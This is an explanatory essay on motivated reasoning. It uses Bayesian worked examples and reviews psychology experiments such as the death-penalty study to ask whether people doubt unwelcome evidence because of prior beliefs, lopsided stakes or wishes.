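# Telling doubt that comes from prior beliefs apart from doubt that comes from wishes

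## Why a person may doubt unwelcome evidence

People tend to check evidence harder when it points to a conclusion they dislike. Psychologists study this habit as motivated reasoning, and most of them start from *The Case for Motivated Reasoning* (Kunda, 1990), which reviews experiments where a wish about the outcome seemed to shape the reasoning. A rival explanation, at least as old, is that people may doubt evidence because what they already know makes it improbable, and would doubt it whether they liked it or not. Anyone who wants to know if their own doubt is fair has to tell these two causes apart, including a journal referee or an AI company employee reviewing a report that a model is unsafe.

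A woman who drinks five cups of coffee a day hears of a study that found coffee bad for the heart. She looks up the paper, decides that the sample was too small, and goes on drinking coffee. She would not have looked it up if the study had found coffee harmless. Her scrutiny, meaning the effort she spends on checking a finding or the further evidence she demands before accepting it, is therefore lopsided. Perhaps she had read for years that coffee is safe, and the result clashed with that belief (prior-driven scrutiny). Perhaps she likes coffee and wanted the result to be false (desire-driven scrutiny). Or perhaps she drives an ambulance at night, and giving up coffee over a false alarm would be worse than drinking it for a few more months until somebody repeats the study (stakes-driven scrutiny). Her behavior would look the same to an onlooker in all three cases.

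### What a reader without wishes should do

The woman's prior is the probability she gives a claim before she sees the new evidence, and her posterior is the probability she gives it afterwards. The likelihood ratio is how many times more probable the evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false. Bayes' rule, the standard rule of probability theory for revising beliefs, ties the three together. It is simplest in odds, where a probability of 0.9 becomes 9 to 1 and a probability of 0.1 becomes 1 to 9:

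posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

Hahn and Harris (2014), two psychologists who reviewed a century of research on bias, defend the rule on the grounds that someone who revises beliefs in any other way will, on average, need more data to be equally accurate.

Improbable claims need more evidence. A finding with a likelihood ratio of 10 raises a claim's probability from 0.5 to 0.91, but it raises the probability of a claim that began at 0.01 only to about 0.09. The second claim needs three such independent findings to reach 0.91. A reader who asks for three studies when one would be enough for a likelier claim is following this arithmetic, and may have no preference about the answer.

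The coffee drinker, though, disliked the result and concluded that the study was bad, which is more suspicious than asking for further studies. Up to a point, Bayes' rule requires judging a method by its conclusion, even though doing so seems wrong.

Two people who read the same methods section, neither of whom wants a particular result, can disagree widely about a study's quality because their priors differ. Suppose both start with a probability of 0.8 that the study is sound, and that a sound study reports the truth 90% of the time and an unsound one 50% of the time. The study reports some claim H. A reader whose prior in H is 0.9 would have expected a sound study to report H with probability 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82, and an unsound one with probability 0.5. The report therefore raises her probability that the study is sound from 0.8 to (0.8 × 0.82) / (0.8 × 0.82 + 0.2 × 0.5), or about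 0.87. A reader whose prior in H is 0.1 would have expected a sound study to report H with probability only 0.18, so his probability that the study is sound falls to 0.144 / 0.244, or about 0.59.

Hahn and Harris make this point without the numbers. Most of what people know comes from other people's reports, and a report that surprises them is some evidence that its source is unreliable. Studies of working scientists show at least the direction of this effect. *The Influence of Prior Beliefs on Scientific Judgments of Evidence Quality* (Koehler, 1993) found that scientists rated research reports higher when the reports agreed with what they already believed, though this alone does not show that they did anything wrong.

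However, this justifies less doubt than it seems to. If H is true, the study had a probability of 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.82 of reporting H, and if H is false, a probability of 0.18. (These match two of the earlier figures only by coincidence.) The likelihood ratio is about 4.6 for both readers, so the believer should move from 0.9 to 0.98 and the sceptic from 0.1 to 0.34. The sceptic should therefore think worse of the study but also find H more than three times as probable as before. If he instead recalculates the likelihood ratio using his lower opinion of the study, he gets 2.8 and moves only to 0.24, but he has then used his prior twice. His lower opinion should instead affect how he weighs the next paper from the same laboratory on an unrelated question. If soundness is a lasting trait of the laboratory, he should give that paper a likelihood ratio of about 2.8, and the believer should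 give it 5.5.

This helps with a disagreement in the literature. *The Evidence for Motivated Reasoning In Climate Change Preference Formation* (Druckman and McGrath, 2018) describes a reader who wants only to be accurate as one who assesses new information independently of her prior belief about the matter. Hahn and Harris deny that accuracy requires this, and hold that people with opposed views need not agree even on how diagnostic a report is. In the example, the readers should disagree about whether the study is sound but agree about its likelihood ratio. They could reasonably differ on the ratio too if they had trusted the source to different degrees from the start, as people usually do in practice.

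The harm an error would do can also raise the demand for evidence, even when beliefs stay the same. Suppose the sceptical reader must decide whether to act as though H were true. If wrongly accepting H and wrongly rejecting it would be equally harmful, he should accept it once it is more probable than not. If wrongly accepting it would be nine times as harmful, he should wait for a probability of 0.9. In general, the threshold is the harm from a wrong acceptance divided by the sum of the two harms. Independent studies of the quality described above, all reporting H, would raise his probability from 0.1 to 0.34, then to 0.70, then to 0.91. He therefore needs two studies if the errors are equally harmful and three if wrongly accepting H is nine times as harmful. In the latter case, he may honestly say after the second study that he thinks H is probably true but still wants another study.

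Lopsided losses, where one kind of error does more harm than the other, are easy to mistake for wishes because both concern what happens to the person if the claim is true, but the two can have opposite effects. Hahn and Harris list lopsided losses among the ways that the badness of an outcome can affect how probable people judge it to be. In the experiment they cite, people gave bad outcomes higher probabilities, whereas wishful thinking would have led them to give lower ones.

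### The cause of a doubt and its accuracy

We can know why the coffee drinker doubts the study without knowing whether she doubts it by the right amount. Doubt is calibrated when its strength matches how often findings of that kind turn out to be wrong. For example, a reader who gives each of a hundred findings a 30% chance of being wrong is calibrated if about thirty of them are. Doubt is wishful when what a person wants makes it stronger or weaker than their information warrants. Wishful doubt that is too weak is easy to overlook, as when the coffee drinker accepts a poor study in praise of coffee because she wants it to be right.

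Doubt can be poorly calibrated without being wishful. The sceptic who counted his prior twice had no preferred answer but still got it wrong. A reader can also apply Bayes' rule correctly to a bad prior. Hutmacher, Reichardt and Altenmüller (2025) point out in *Known Unknowns in Motivated Reasoning* that weighing new evidence against old is only as rational as the way the person acquired the old evidence, and that people choose whom to trust. If the coffee drinker's confidence rests on a trade association's leaflets, her doubt comes from her prior beliefs but is poorly justified.

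Whether someone revised a belief sensibly is a separate question from whether the belief now agrees with the best science. Druckman and McGrath cite an experiment in which both liberals and conservatives moved towards believing in a climate conspiracy after watching a video that alleged one, and other work in which people believed more firmly in climate change on unusually warm days. In both cases people took in the new information regardless of what they had thought before, as a reader without a motive should, but the information was poor.

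A wish can push someone towards the truth. Kunda describes an experiment by Ginossar and Trope that used a well-known puzzle about a hit-and-run accident. A witness says that the car was green, and participants learn how reliable the witness is and how common green cars are. People typically ignore the second figure, although Bayes' rule requires them to use it as their prior. When the experimenters asked participants to answer as the lawyer of the green car company, they used it, and gave much lower estimates of the probability that the car was green when green cars were rare. The role gave them a reason to look for a consideration that helped their client, and the one they found was valid. Kunda allows that the role may simply have made them think harder. An assigned role is also weaker than a real wish. Similarly, the coffee drinker may have looked for a flaw because she wanted to find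 one, but the sample may still have been too small.

A single case is weak evidence of how well calibrated a person is. Hahn and Harris argue that a tendency counts as a bias only if it deviates from accuracy on average, over many cases. They cite a computer simulation by Olsson in which artificial Bayesian agents exchanged reports and lowered their trust in sources that surprised them. Some agents ended up firmly believing a falsehood and distrusting everyone who disagreed, but most converged on the truth. Trusting surprising sources less can therefore lead one person badly wrong on one question and still be a good policy. The simulation shows what such a policy can achieve but not how well people carry it out, because its agents had no wishes and applied the rule correctly.

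### Why prior and wish are hard to separate

One way to separate the effects of wishes and prior beliefs would be to study how people treat evidence about a claim they want to be true but expect to be false. Such people are hard to find. Somebody who supports a policy usually thinks it works, and may support it for that reason. People can also come to believe what suits them. Hutmacher and colleagues quote Ditto and colleagues as saying that, in politics, evidence for a conclusion a person wants nearly always fits what the person already believes. Wishes and beliefs can also coincide when people have a habit to defend. Kunda cites a 1965 study in which smokers were less persuaded than non-smokers by the US Surgeon General's report on the dangers of smoking. Smokers had good reason to wish the report wrong, but they may also have thought smoking fairly safe before they read it, which would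 help explain why they smoked.

Two explanations are observationally equivalent when they predict the same data. Druckman and McGrath find this problem throughout the research on climate opinion. A reader may reject a scientific report to protect a belief or because he honestly distrusts scientists, and the response is the same either way. Laboratory experiments can have the same problem, because changing a study's conclusion changes both how plausible and how welcome it is. There is also a theorem that changes in belief alone cannot reveal a motive.

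Kunda distinguished accuracy motives, which make a person want to reach the right conclusion, whatever it is, from directional motives, which make a person want to reach a particular one. Experimenters typically create an accuracy motive by making a wrong judgement more serious without making any answer more attractive, for example by telling participants that they will have to justify themselves to others. People given such instructions relied less on first impressions and ethnic stereotypes, though in some of the experiments only if they heard the instruction before they saw the information. This resembles stakes-driven scrutiny but isn't quite the same, because making both errors worse together makes checking more worthwhile without changing the threshold for acceptance. The ambulance driver's threshold moves because one error is worse for her than the other.

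Kunda argues that directional motives have limited power. People believe what they want only if they can build a case for it that might persuade a neutral observer, and the wish influences which memories, facts and rules of inference come to mind. Her cleanest evidence is an experiment in which participants saw a man get a perfect score on a history quiz and expected to play either with him or against him. Those who expected him as a partner rated him better at history than those who expected him as an opponent, and they attributed less of his success to luck. The assignment was random and carried no information about his ability, so prior beliefs cannot explain the gap. The effect was limited, since even the future opponents rated him above average.

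That shows that a wish can affect how someone judges a person, but the evidence on scientific findings is less conclusive, as Kunda grants. In her own study, participants read an article claiming that caffeine was dangerous for women. Women who consumed a lot of caffeine were less convinced than women who consumed little, but only when the article described the danger as serious, and men showed no such difference. Kunda assumed that the men had the same prior beliefs as the women, which would leave the personal threat as the cause. The comparison is good, but it does not fully rule out a difference in prior beliefs, because a woman who has drunk coffee for years without harm has some evidence from her own experience about what caffeine does to women, which a man does not.

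Kunda concluded that a single motivational process explained the experiments as a whole more simply than a separate explanation based on prior beliefs for each one. Hahn and Harris are not persuaded. They report that decades of controlled experiments have found little evidence that wanting an outcome directly raises the probability people give it. The two positions are closer than they sound, because Kunda also attributes most of the effect to how people search for evidence. She allows that a wish may only affect which question people ask, such as "is this study flawed?", and that they may then reach the answer they want through the ordinary tendency to find what they look for.

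Prior beliefs may lead a person to look for flaws in evidence just as wishes do. Kunda cites an experiment she ran with Sherman in which people scrutinized implausible evidence, that caffeine might be good for their health, about as critically as threatening evidence. How hard a person looks for flaws therefore doesn't show whether a belief or a wish prompted the search. Kunda suggested that researchers might do better to study the shared mechanism than to try to separate the two causes. But the cause still matters to anyone who has to answer the doubter. Druckman and McGrath observe that a reader who wants to be accurate will change his mind once the evidence meets his standards of credibility, or once someone changes those standards. A reader who wants to reach a particular conclusion will not change his mind until someone addresses that motive.

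## Experiments in which people judge studies they agree or disagree with

In the best-known experiment on how people treat unwelcome findings, Lord, Ross and Lepper (1979, *Biased Assimilation and Attitude Polarization*) showed supporters and opponents of the death penalty the same two studies, one finding that it deters murder and the other that it does not. Each side thought better of the study it agreed with and reported being surer of its view afterwards. The participants had strong beliefs as well as strong feelings, and either could have produced the ratings, though many researchers took the results as evidence that people judge studies by what they want to be true.

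According to Guess and Coppock (2020), two political scientists who repeated the experiment, the original experimenters surveyed 151 Stanford undergraduates and picked 48 whose answers about capital punishment were strong and consistent, 24 on each side. Each participant first read a card giving only one study's result and rated how far it had changed their views, from -8 to 8. They then read about the study's method and criticisms of it, rated how well the researchers had done the study and how convincing it was, and again rated the change in their views. They repeated these steps with a second study. The experimenters had invented both studies, one comparing murder rates over time and the other comparing them across states. They varied which method went with which conclusion, so a real difference in quality between the methods could not explain the experiment's result.

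Supporters gave the study that found deterrence an average of 1.5 for quality and the other study -1.6. Opponents gave them -2.1 and -0.3, so they thought poorly of both but much worse of the one they disagreed with. The participants' reports of how their belief in deterrence had changed are more surprising:

| What participants had read | Supporters | Opponents |
|---|---|---|
| Result only, study finding deterrence | +1.9 | +0.7 |
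| Result only, study finding no deterrence | -0.9 | -1.6 |
| Details and criticisms, study finding deterrence | +0.7 | -1.0 |
| Details and criticisms, study finding no deterrence | +0.7 | -0.8 |

After seeing only a result, both sides said they had moved towards it. After reading the details and criticisms, each side said that both studies had strengthened its original view. The criticisms may have given people reasons to dismiss the study they disagreed with, which would fit Kunda's claim that people believe what they want only when they can build a case for it. But someone with a strong prior and no wishes could have used the same criticisms to dismiss that study.

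Lord and colleagues did not think the lopsided ratings were a mistake in themselves. They granted that a physicist would be right to distrust a new way of measuring the speed of light if it gave the wrong speed. They thought participants erred afterwards, by using evidence they had already judged in the light of a belief to support that same belief. They did not mention wishes in making either point.

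### Beliefs that nobody has a reason to care about

Koehler tested whether people still favor studies they agree with when they have little reason to wish for either conclusion. In his first experiment, he made up scientific issues and led 297 advanced graduate students in the sciences to believe one side of each. The students then rated research reports that agreed or disagreed with those beliefs. They rated the reports that agreed as better research, and the difference was larger among students with stronger beliefs.

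Participants in the death penalty experiment already had both beliefs and wishes about the issue, and the experimenters could not change one without the other. Koehler instead gave students a belief about an issue that was new to them. They had no habit, career or party that depended on the answer, so a wish for one answer is a poor explanation of their ratings.

Bayes' rule also predicts the effect of belief strength. Suppose two readers don't care whether a claim is true, and both think the study from the earlier example is 80% likely to be sound before seeing its result. If the first reader's prior for the claim is 0.7, a report in favor of it raises the probability that the study is sound to 0.84, and a report against it lowers that probability to 0.73. If the second reader's prior is 0.9, the figures are 0.87 and 0.59, so the gap is more than twice as large.

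Some motive may remain even here. Psychologists since the 1950s have argued that people dislike holding beliefs that clash, and a student might resent a report for contradicting something he had just accepted. That would be a wish to be consistent, rather than a wish for the claim to be true or false. It could matter more when people commit themselves first. Masnick and Zimmerman, in *Evaluating Scientific Research in the Context of Prior Belief*, asked 94 people to state a belief about a study's outcome before they read the report. Those whose belief the report confirmed rated its method more highly and its findings as more important and interesting, perhaps because they enjoyed being right.

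Koehler's experiment shows that a prior belief is enough to produce lopsided ratings. It leaves open whether wishes add to the effect when people care about the answer, and so does his second experiment, which used people who cared a great deal. For the second experiment, according to the blog post *Koehler's influence on my prior beliefs* (2013), he wrote to 195 parapsychologists and 131 sceptics and asked each to evaluate an invented study of extrasensory perception. The study was a ganzfeld experiment, in which a "receiver" in mild sensory deprivation tries to pick up an image that a "sender" elsewhere is looking at. Koehler varied whether the study found an effect and how well it was designed, for example how well it separated the sender from the receiver and whether the judges were blind to the right answer.

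About 38% of the parapsychologists (roughly 74 people) and 30% of the sceptics (roughly 39) replied. Both groups gave higher ratings to studies that agreed with their views. The tendency was somewhat stronger among the sceptics, but the difference between the groups was not statistically significant by the usual standard. The sceptics may have wanted more strongly to be right. Or they may have been surer that extrasensory perception does not exist than the parapsychologists were that it does, in which case the first experiment would lead us to expect the same difference.

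Scientists who review for journals behave similarly. In *Publication Prejudices*, Mahoney (1977) sent 75 reviewers manuscripts that described identical procedures but reported different results, and found that the reviewers were strongly biased against results that contradicted their own theoretical views. They also agreed poorly with one another. Reviewers believe their theories and may have built careers on them, so the bias could come from prior beliefs or from wishes, as in Koehler's second experiment.

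The effect can be large enough to be a problem, whatever its cause. *People struggle to separate argument quality from their own political opinions* (Hedrih, 2025) reports on three experiments in which people's prior beliefs affected their ratings of political arguments more than the arguments' quality did. *Biased Belief in the Bayesian Brain* (Tappin and Gadsby, 2019) defends judging a source by what it says as sensible, particularly when better information about its reliability is scarce. But participants in the three experiments could read the arguments themselves, and a reader who can see that an argument is bad shouldn't need to rely on whether he likes or expects its conclusion.

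### Counting a prior twice

The error that Lord and colleagues described is the one the sceptic made in the earlier example, when he used his prior of 0.1 in the claim H twice. The study's report of H could have come about in four ways. Each product below multiplies the probability that H is true or false, the probability that the study is sound or unsound, and the probability that such a study would then report H:

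| | Study is sound | Study is unsound |
|---|---|---|
| H is true | 0.1 × 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.072 | 0.1 × 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.010 |
| H is false | 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.072 | 0.9 × 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.090 |

Dividing the top row of the table by the total of 0.244 gives the sceptic's 0.34 for H, and dividing the left column by the same total gives his 0.59 for the study's being sound. Each cell already includes his prior once, so both answers take it into account. When he weighed the study again using the 0.59 and ended at 0.24, he counted his doubt about H twice, first against the study and then against H.

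With a single study, this mistake only makes him too slow to change his mind, but with two opposed studies, as in the death penalty experiment, it can move people's opinions further apart. Suppose a second study of the same kind reports that H is false. Nobody had reason beforehand to think either study better, so the two results cancel and the sceptic's probability for H should stay at 0.1. If he first judges each study by his prior, however, he will think the study that reported H is 59% likely to be sound and the other 87% likely. Weighing them accordingly then lowers his probability for H from 0.1 to about 0.05. A believer who makes the same mistake goes from 0.9 to about 0.95.

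Two readers with opposing beliefs can both become more extreme after reading evidence that should not have changed their views, and each can judge the study on the other side to be worse. Lord and colleagues reported this pattern, but it can arise even when neither reader wants a particular conclusion to be true. So even clear proof that people reason badly in this way would not show that a wish was the cause.

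A reader's prior may affect how far he trusts the same laboratory on other topics, and he may also reasonably use it to choose which study to check first. If he finds a flaw he did not know about, such as a missing control group, he should lower the study's likelihood ratio, because the flaw would weaken the study whatever its result. He should not lower the ratio just because he finds the conclusion improbable.

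Edwards and Smith (1996), in *A Disconfirmation Bias in the Evaluation of Arguments*, found that people spent longer on arguments that conflicted with their prior beliefs and put more effort into refuting them. This extra scrutiny need not mislead a reader who remembers that the arguments he did not check probably contain flaws too. But if he finds three faults in the unwelcome study and takes the lack of known faults in the other as a sign of quality, he will drift towards what he already believed. Tappin and Gadsby allow that people might combine new information with old as Bayes' rule requires, but gather the new information lopsidedly and fail to correct for it.

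### Calling evidence weak and still moving towards it

Ratings of quality are therefore only indirect evidence about whether people reason well. Gerber and Green (1999) argue in *Misperceptions About Perceptual Bias* that a good Bayesian will often call evidence unconvincing and yet revise her beliefs in its direction. In their example, a manager has looked at an employee's work, talked to a dozen of his colleagues, and concluded that he is not doing a good job. A thirteenth colleague then says that the employee is very capable. The manager has no prior reason to trust this colleague less than the others, but the colleague is most likely a poor judge or happened to see an unusually good day's work. She should still think slightly better of the employee than before.

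Gerber and Green work this out for beliefs about a quantity, such as how corrupt a politician is. The reader has an estimate and is uncertain about it, with variance σ₀². A report arrives that is itself imprecise, with variance σ₁². If both uncertainties follow the normal (bell-shaped) distribution, then:

new estimate = old estimate + (report − old estimate) × σ₀² / (σ₀² + σ₁²)

Suppose a reader rates a politician's corruption at 2, with a standard deviation of 1, and then sees a report that rates it at 6, with a standard deviation of 2. She should move a fifth of the way toward the report's estimate, to 2.8, and think there is only about one chance in 6,000 that the politician is at least as corrupt as the report indicates. If asked whether the report was convincing, she could honestly say no, even though she had changed her mind by the right amount.

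An experiment that records only how people rate a study can't show whether their doubt comes from prior beliefs or from wishes. Tappin and Gadsby call such ratings "symmetrically undiagnostic", meaning that they are poor evidence both for and against the idea that people form beliefs roughly as Bayes' rule requires. They were replying to the philosopher Daniel Williams, who had cited confirmation bias and motivated reasoning as evidence that healthy people don't form beliefs this way. Tappin and Gadsby don't claim that people do follow the rule. A Bayesian model with enough freedom in its priors and likelihoods can fit almost any set of ratings, so a good fit is weak evidence that people reason this way.

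Gerber and Green describe a death penalty experiment by Schuette and Fazio in which people's attitudes again predicted their ratings of the research, except among participants who had been told that their ratings would be compared with those of an expert panel. This exception does not settle whether the lopsided ratings came from wishes or from prior beliefs. If they came only from honest use of prior beliefs, a reason to be accurate might not seem likely to remove them, but the instruction also changed the question. Participants who expect a comparison with experts may try to guess what experts would say about the method, and their own opinions of the death penalty are of little use for that.

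### Whether shared evidence must bring people together

Polarization seems harder to excuse than a harsh rating, because two people who see the same evidence move in opposite directions, away from each other. This normally can't happen in Gerber and Green's model, because each person's estimate moves towards the average of the new evidence. Two people on the same side of that average therefore move in the same direction, and people on opposite sides move closer together.

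One of the two exceptions they allow is that people may weigh the consequences of a policy differently. If one study shows that executions deter murder and another shows that innocent people are sometimes executed, a reader who cares most about the murder rate may come to favor capital punishment while a reader horrified by wrongful executions turns against it, even if both believe the same facts. This cannot explain all of Lord and colleagues' result, because their participants also reported moving apart on whether the death penalty deters murder, which is a factual question.

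The other exception is that people may trust the same evidence to different degrees. Someone who trusts comparisons over time more than comparisons between states will be moved more by a study that uses comparisons over time. Gerber and Green doubt that this explains the laboratory results. The experimenters varied which method went with which conclusion, so such preferences should roughly average out across participants.

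Differences in background belief can have a stronger effect, since the same evidence can make one reader more confident of a claim and another less. Suppose a coffee trade association announces that coffee is safe. One reader gives coffee a 0.7 probability of being safe and believes the association would be twice as likely to make the announcement if that were true. Another gives it a probability of 0.3 and believes the association speaks up mainly when damaging research is about to appear, which makes the announcement three times as likely if coffee is harmful. The first reader should raise the probability to 0.82, and the second should lower it to about 0.13. Both have applied Bayes' rule correctly to the same announcement and ended further apart. Benoît and Dubra (2016) similarly argue in *A Theory of Rational Attitude Polarization* that the polarization in the death penalty experiment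 is consistent with an unbiased evaluation of the evidence.

So polarization need not be irrational, but this defense works only if the participants held certain other beliefs that lined up with their views on the death penalty, for example that researchers who find deterrence tend to be ideologues. Swapping the methods would not cancel out a belief of that kind. Some students plausibly thought this way, but the experimenters did not ask. The defense therefore shows that a reasonable person could have given the same answers, but it does not show that the participants were reasonable.

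### Attempts to reproduce the polarization

There may have been little polarization to explain. Lord and colleagues asked participants how much their views had changed, rather than comparing their views before and after they read the studies. People may be poor judges of such changes. Someone who has just spent ten minutes defending an opinion could easily report holding it more strongly.

Miller, McHoskey and colleagues (1993) tested this in four studies. Participants again gave higher ratings to essays they agreed with, and on capital punishment they again reported that their views had become more extreme. But according to Gerber and Green, the experimenters found no polarization when they measured opinions directly before and after, and very little sign of it in essays that participants wrote afterwards. In Munro and Ditto's experiments on stereotypes of gay people, participants also said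 that they had polarized, but measurements of their beliefs showed no polarization.

Guess and Coppock repeated the original procedure with 118 people online in 2014 and got almost the same ratings of the two studies. Participants reported that their own views changed in the same directions as in 1979, but by two to three times as much. Their main criticism of the original experiment is that every participant saw both studies, so there was no comparison group to show the effect of the evidence. When Guess and Coppock randomly assigned people to read different amounts of evidence for and against deterrence, people on both sides moved in the direction of the evidence they had read. Direct measurements of the change and participants' own reports both showed this.

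Bardolph and Coulson (2017), in *Belief Updating and Argument Evaluation*, gave 124 students arguments on issues such as abortion, animal testing and school uniforms. Each student read six arguments for a policy on one issue, six against a policy on another, and three of each on a third. Students rated arguments higher when they agreed with them, and this gap was largest among those with the most extreme opinions. Even so, their opinions did not polarize. On average, they became more favorable after arguments in favor, became less favorable after arguments against, and did not change after a mixture. Students who rated an argument highly tended to move towards it whether or not they had agreed with it at the start.

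Guess and Coppock report that, among replications of the death penalty experiment, none that measured change directly has found polarization, but Gerber and Green cite a capital punishment study by Pomerantz and colleagues that supports it. They also cite a 1975 experiment by Batson in which Christians who accepted a made-up report of evidence against the Resurrection became somewhat firmer in their faith, while nonbelievers became more sceptical. Only 19 participants accepted the report. Kuhn and Lao (1996), in *Effects of Evidence on Attitudes*, conclude that polarization after mixed evidence is real but infrequent. They count people as polarized only if they went from a moderate view to an extreme one, not if they had no view and formed one.

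Outside the laboratory, Gerber and Green looked at yearly approval ratings of American presidents from 1953 to 1988. Democrats and Republicans disagreed about how good a president was, but they largely agreed about whether he was getting better or worse, and the yearly changes in their ratings had a correlation of 0.77. If each group had ignored bad news about its own side, the ratings should often have moved in different directions. Gerber and Green also found no clear sign that either group reacted less to unfavorable news than to favorable news.

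A related claim is that correcting people's mistakes can backfire, making them believe the mistake more firmly. Williams treated this as the most damaging evidence against Bayesian accounts of belief, because someone who takes evidence against a claim as support for it seems to be updating in the wrong direction. The most famous case is a 2010 experiment by Nyhan and Reifler, in which American conservatives who read a correction became more confident that weapons of mass destruction had been found in Iraq. Tappin and Gadsby point out that the effect did not recur in Nyhan and Reifler's second experiment. They also cite five experiments by Wood and Porter, with more than 10,000 participants and 52 political topics, in which no cases appeared. Backfire seems to be rare, although Tappin and Gadsby selected the experiments they review to make a point, not to count cases systematically.

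People who do not polarize may still have a milder bias. Gerber and Green also model a partisan who sees every piece of bad news about his party as a fixed fraction less bad than it is. Given only bad news, he still moves in the right direction, but not as far as he should. When the evidence is mixed, the right response depends on the question. On a yes-or-no question, two equally good studies with opposite results should leave everyone's beliefs unchanged. But if the question is how many murders an execution prevents, the average of the two studies may lie between the two sides' estimates, in which case both sides should move towards it. People who do not move might then be resisting the evidence, and an experimenter looking only for polarization would miss this.

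To detect bias of this size, experimenters need to know how far a person's belief should have moved, which depends on more than whether they were for or against something at the start. Two people who both think deterrence is 70% likely should respond differently to the same study if one has read thirty papers on the subject and the other is guessing. Tappin and Gadsby therefore recommend measuring how confident people are in their prior beliefs as well as what those beliefs are. This would give a firmer standard for judging whether someone's belief moved too little, but it would not by itself show whether a wish was holding them back, since the belief of someone who counts an honest prior twice will also move too little.

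## The objection that changing a study's conclusion changes more than the motive

In the death penalty experiment, every participant arrived with both a belief and a wish. One apparent remedy is to randomly assign half of the participants to read that a study found one thing and the other half to read that the same study found the opposite. Any systematic difference between the two groups' ratings must then come from the conclusion. Researchers have often attributed this difference to what participants wanted to be true. Tappin, Pennycook and Rand (2020) argue in *Thinking clearly about causal inferences of politically motivated reasoning* that this inference often fails, because reversing a conclusion changes more than how welcome it is.

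### Two ways to make the same material unwelcome

Their argument concerns two experimental designs. In the first, outcome switching, everyone sees the same study, but the experimenter varies the conclusion it supposedly reached. Kahan (2013), a law professor at Yale, gave 1,750 American adults the Cognitive Reflection Test, a few short problems with tempting wrong answers. He told some of them that people who accept climate change do better on the test, and told others that they do worse. He then asked how well the test measures whether someone is reflective and open-minded. Liberals rated the test higher if they had been told that people who accept climate change do better on it, and conservatives rated it higher if they had been told the opposite.

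The other design uses a party cue, a label showing which party or politician endorses a claim or policy. *At Least Bias Is Bipartisan* (Ditto, Liu and colleagues, 2018) describes a well-known example from 2003, in which the psychologist Geoffrey Cohen showed Democrats and Republicans a welfare policy. He told some participants that most Democrats in Congress strongly supported it and others that most Republicans did. Members of each party liked the same policy better when they thought their own side backed it.

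These people may have judged as they did because they wanted their own side to be right, but whether the experiments show this is an open question.

### What random assignment leaves open

Random assignment makes two groups alike, apart from luck, until the experimenter treats them differently. It does not ensure that the treatment changes only what the experimenter means to change. Suppose a hospital picks patients at random to receive a new drug, and nurses visit those patients every day to give it, while the other patients see nobody. If the treated patients recover faster, the cause could be the drug, the visits or both. To credit the drug, the hospital has to assume that assignment affected recovery only through the drug, an assumption called excludability.

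Tappin and colleagues apply the same reasoning to political experiments. Researchers want to show that the desire for a politically convenient conclusion changes how people reason. They cannot assign this desire directly, so they give participants a sentence, such as "people who accept climate change do better on this test", and rely on it to create the desire in some readers and not in others. The experiment supports their claim only if the sentence affects reasoning through that desire alone. But the sentence also changes other things that would affect the reasoning of even a reader with no political motive, so the experiment shows that the sentence affects reasoning without showing why.

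Besides the reader's motive, outcome switching most obviously changes how well the conclusion fits what the reader already believes. Take a conservative in Kahan's experiment who has long thought that people who worry about climate change are credulous. If he hears that they scored as more reflective, he has some reason to think the test doesn't work. Similarly, a bathroom scale that shows a toddler as heavier than his father is probably broken, and you can think so without wanting the father to be heavier. The reported result made the test both unwelcome and implausible to the conservative, and had the opposite effects on a liberal with the opposite belief.

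This can produce a large effect without any wish. Suppose a thousand readers each had a prior of 0.9, like the believer in the earlier example, and an experimenter tossed a coin to decide which result to show each of them. The two groups' estimates of the probability that the study was sound would differ by 28 percentage points, even if none of the readers cared about the answer. A larger sample would only measure the gap more precisely. Koehler's experiment with graduate students suggests that real people behave in roughly this way.

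Changing who endorses a policy changes the information people have about it. Members of Congress have staff who read bills, so a voter who shares a party's goals learns something about a bill when that party supports it. Suppose she has no idea whether a welfare bill would do what she wants, and gives it a probability of 0.5. She thinks her own party backs 80% of the bills that would do what she wants and 20% of those that would not, while the other party backs 30% of the first kind and 60% of the second. Her probability should rise to 0.8 if she hears that her own party supports the bill, and fall to 0.33 if she hears that the other party does.

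If people use party cues in this way, cues should matter less to those who know what the policy contains. Had the voter first read the bill and become 95% sure that it would do what she wanted, the same two endorsements would have moved her to 99% and 90%, a gap of 8 points instead of 47. *Estimating the causal effects of cognitive effort and policy information* (Tappin and Mckay, 2026) tested this in two large experiments. Giving people information about a policy weakened the influence of party cues. Getting them to think harder did not weaken it by itself, which makes sense if thinking harder gives a voter no new information about the policy.

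The result fits the view that people use party cues in place of missing information, but a motive could produce it too. On Kunda's account, people can believe what they wish only if they can build a case for it, and the details of a bad policy make it harder to build one for their own party. So the experiments are better evidence of when cues matter than of whether people follow them out of loyalty.

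Tappin and colleagues object to an inference, and their objection doesn't show that wishes have no influence on how partisans reason. Someone can accept the objection and still believe, on other grounds, that most partisans are thoroughly biased.

### Trust in sources, and climate change

Druckman and McGrath make a similar argument about climate change, but theirs concerns trust in sources rather than beliefs about the issue. Republicans in the United States are much less likely than Democrats to believe that human activity is a primary cause of climate change. A prominent explanation is that Republicans reject information that contradicts what they already think. Druckman and McGrath reply that honest differences over what counts as credible evidence would explain the findings equally well.

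Suppose two people each give a probability of 0.5 to the claim that humans are the main cause of global warming, and a panel of scientists then reports that they are. The first person thinks the panel would report this 95% of the time if it were true and 10% of the time if it were false. The second agrees about the 95% but thinks the panel would report it 80% of the time even if it were false, because he believes that scientists lose their grants if they disagree. The first should move to 0.90 and the second only to 0.54. Both wanted an accurate answer and began with the same belief about the climate.

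An experimenter who measured people's beliefs about the issue beforehand would find that these two people started with the same belief and then diverged. If the first was a Democrat and the second a Republican, she might attribute the difference to party loyalty. To avoid this mistake, she would also have to ask how much they trusted scientists.

The second person may have come to distrust scientists years ago because it suited him, but an experiment on how he reads this one report could not detect that.

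### Whether skilled reasoners are more biased

In Kahan's experiment, participants who scored highest on the Cognitive Reflection Test were the most likely to let their politics affect how they rated the test. He concluded that the bias comes from the benefit people get from holding beliefs that mark them as loyal members of a group, rather than from lazy thinking. On his account, people who are better at reasoning are better at reaching such beliefs. If so, teaching people to reason more carefully could make political disputes about facts worse.

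Surveys show a similar pattern. According to *Pro‐Science Beliefs*, partisans who are good at reflective thinking disagree with one another more than other partisans do about climate change, stem cell research, the big bang and evolution.

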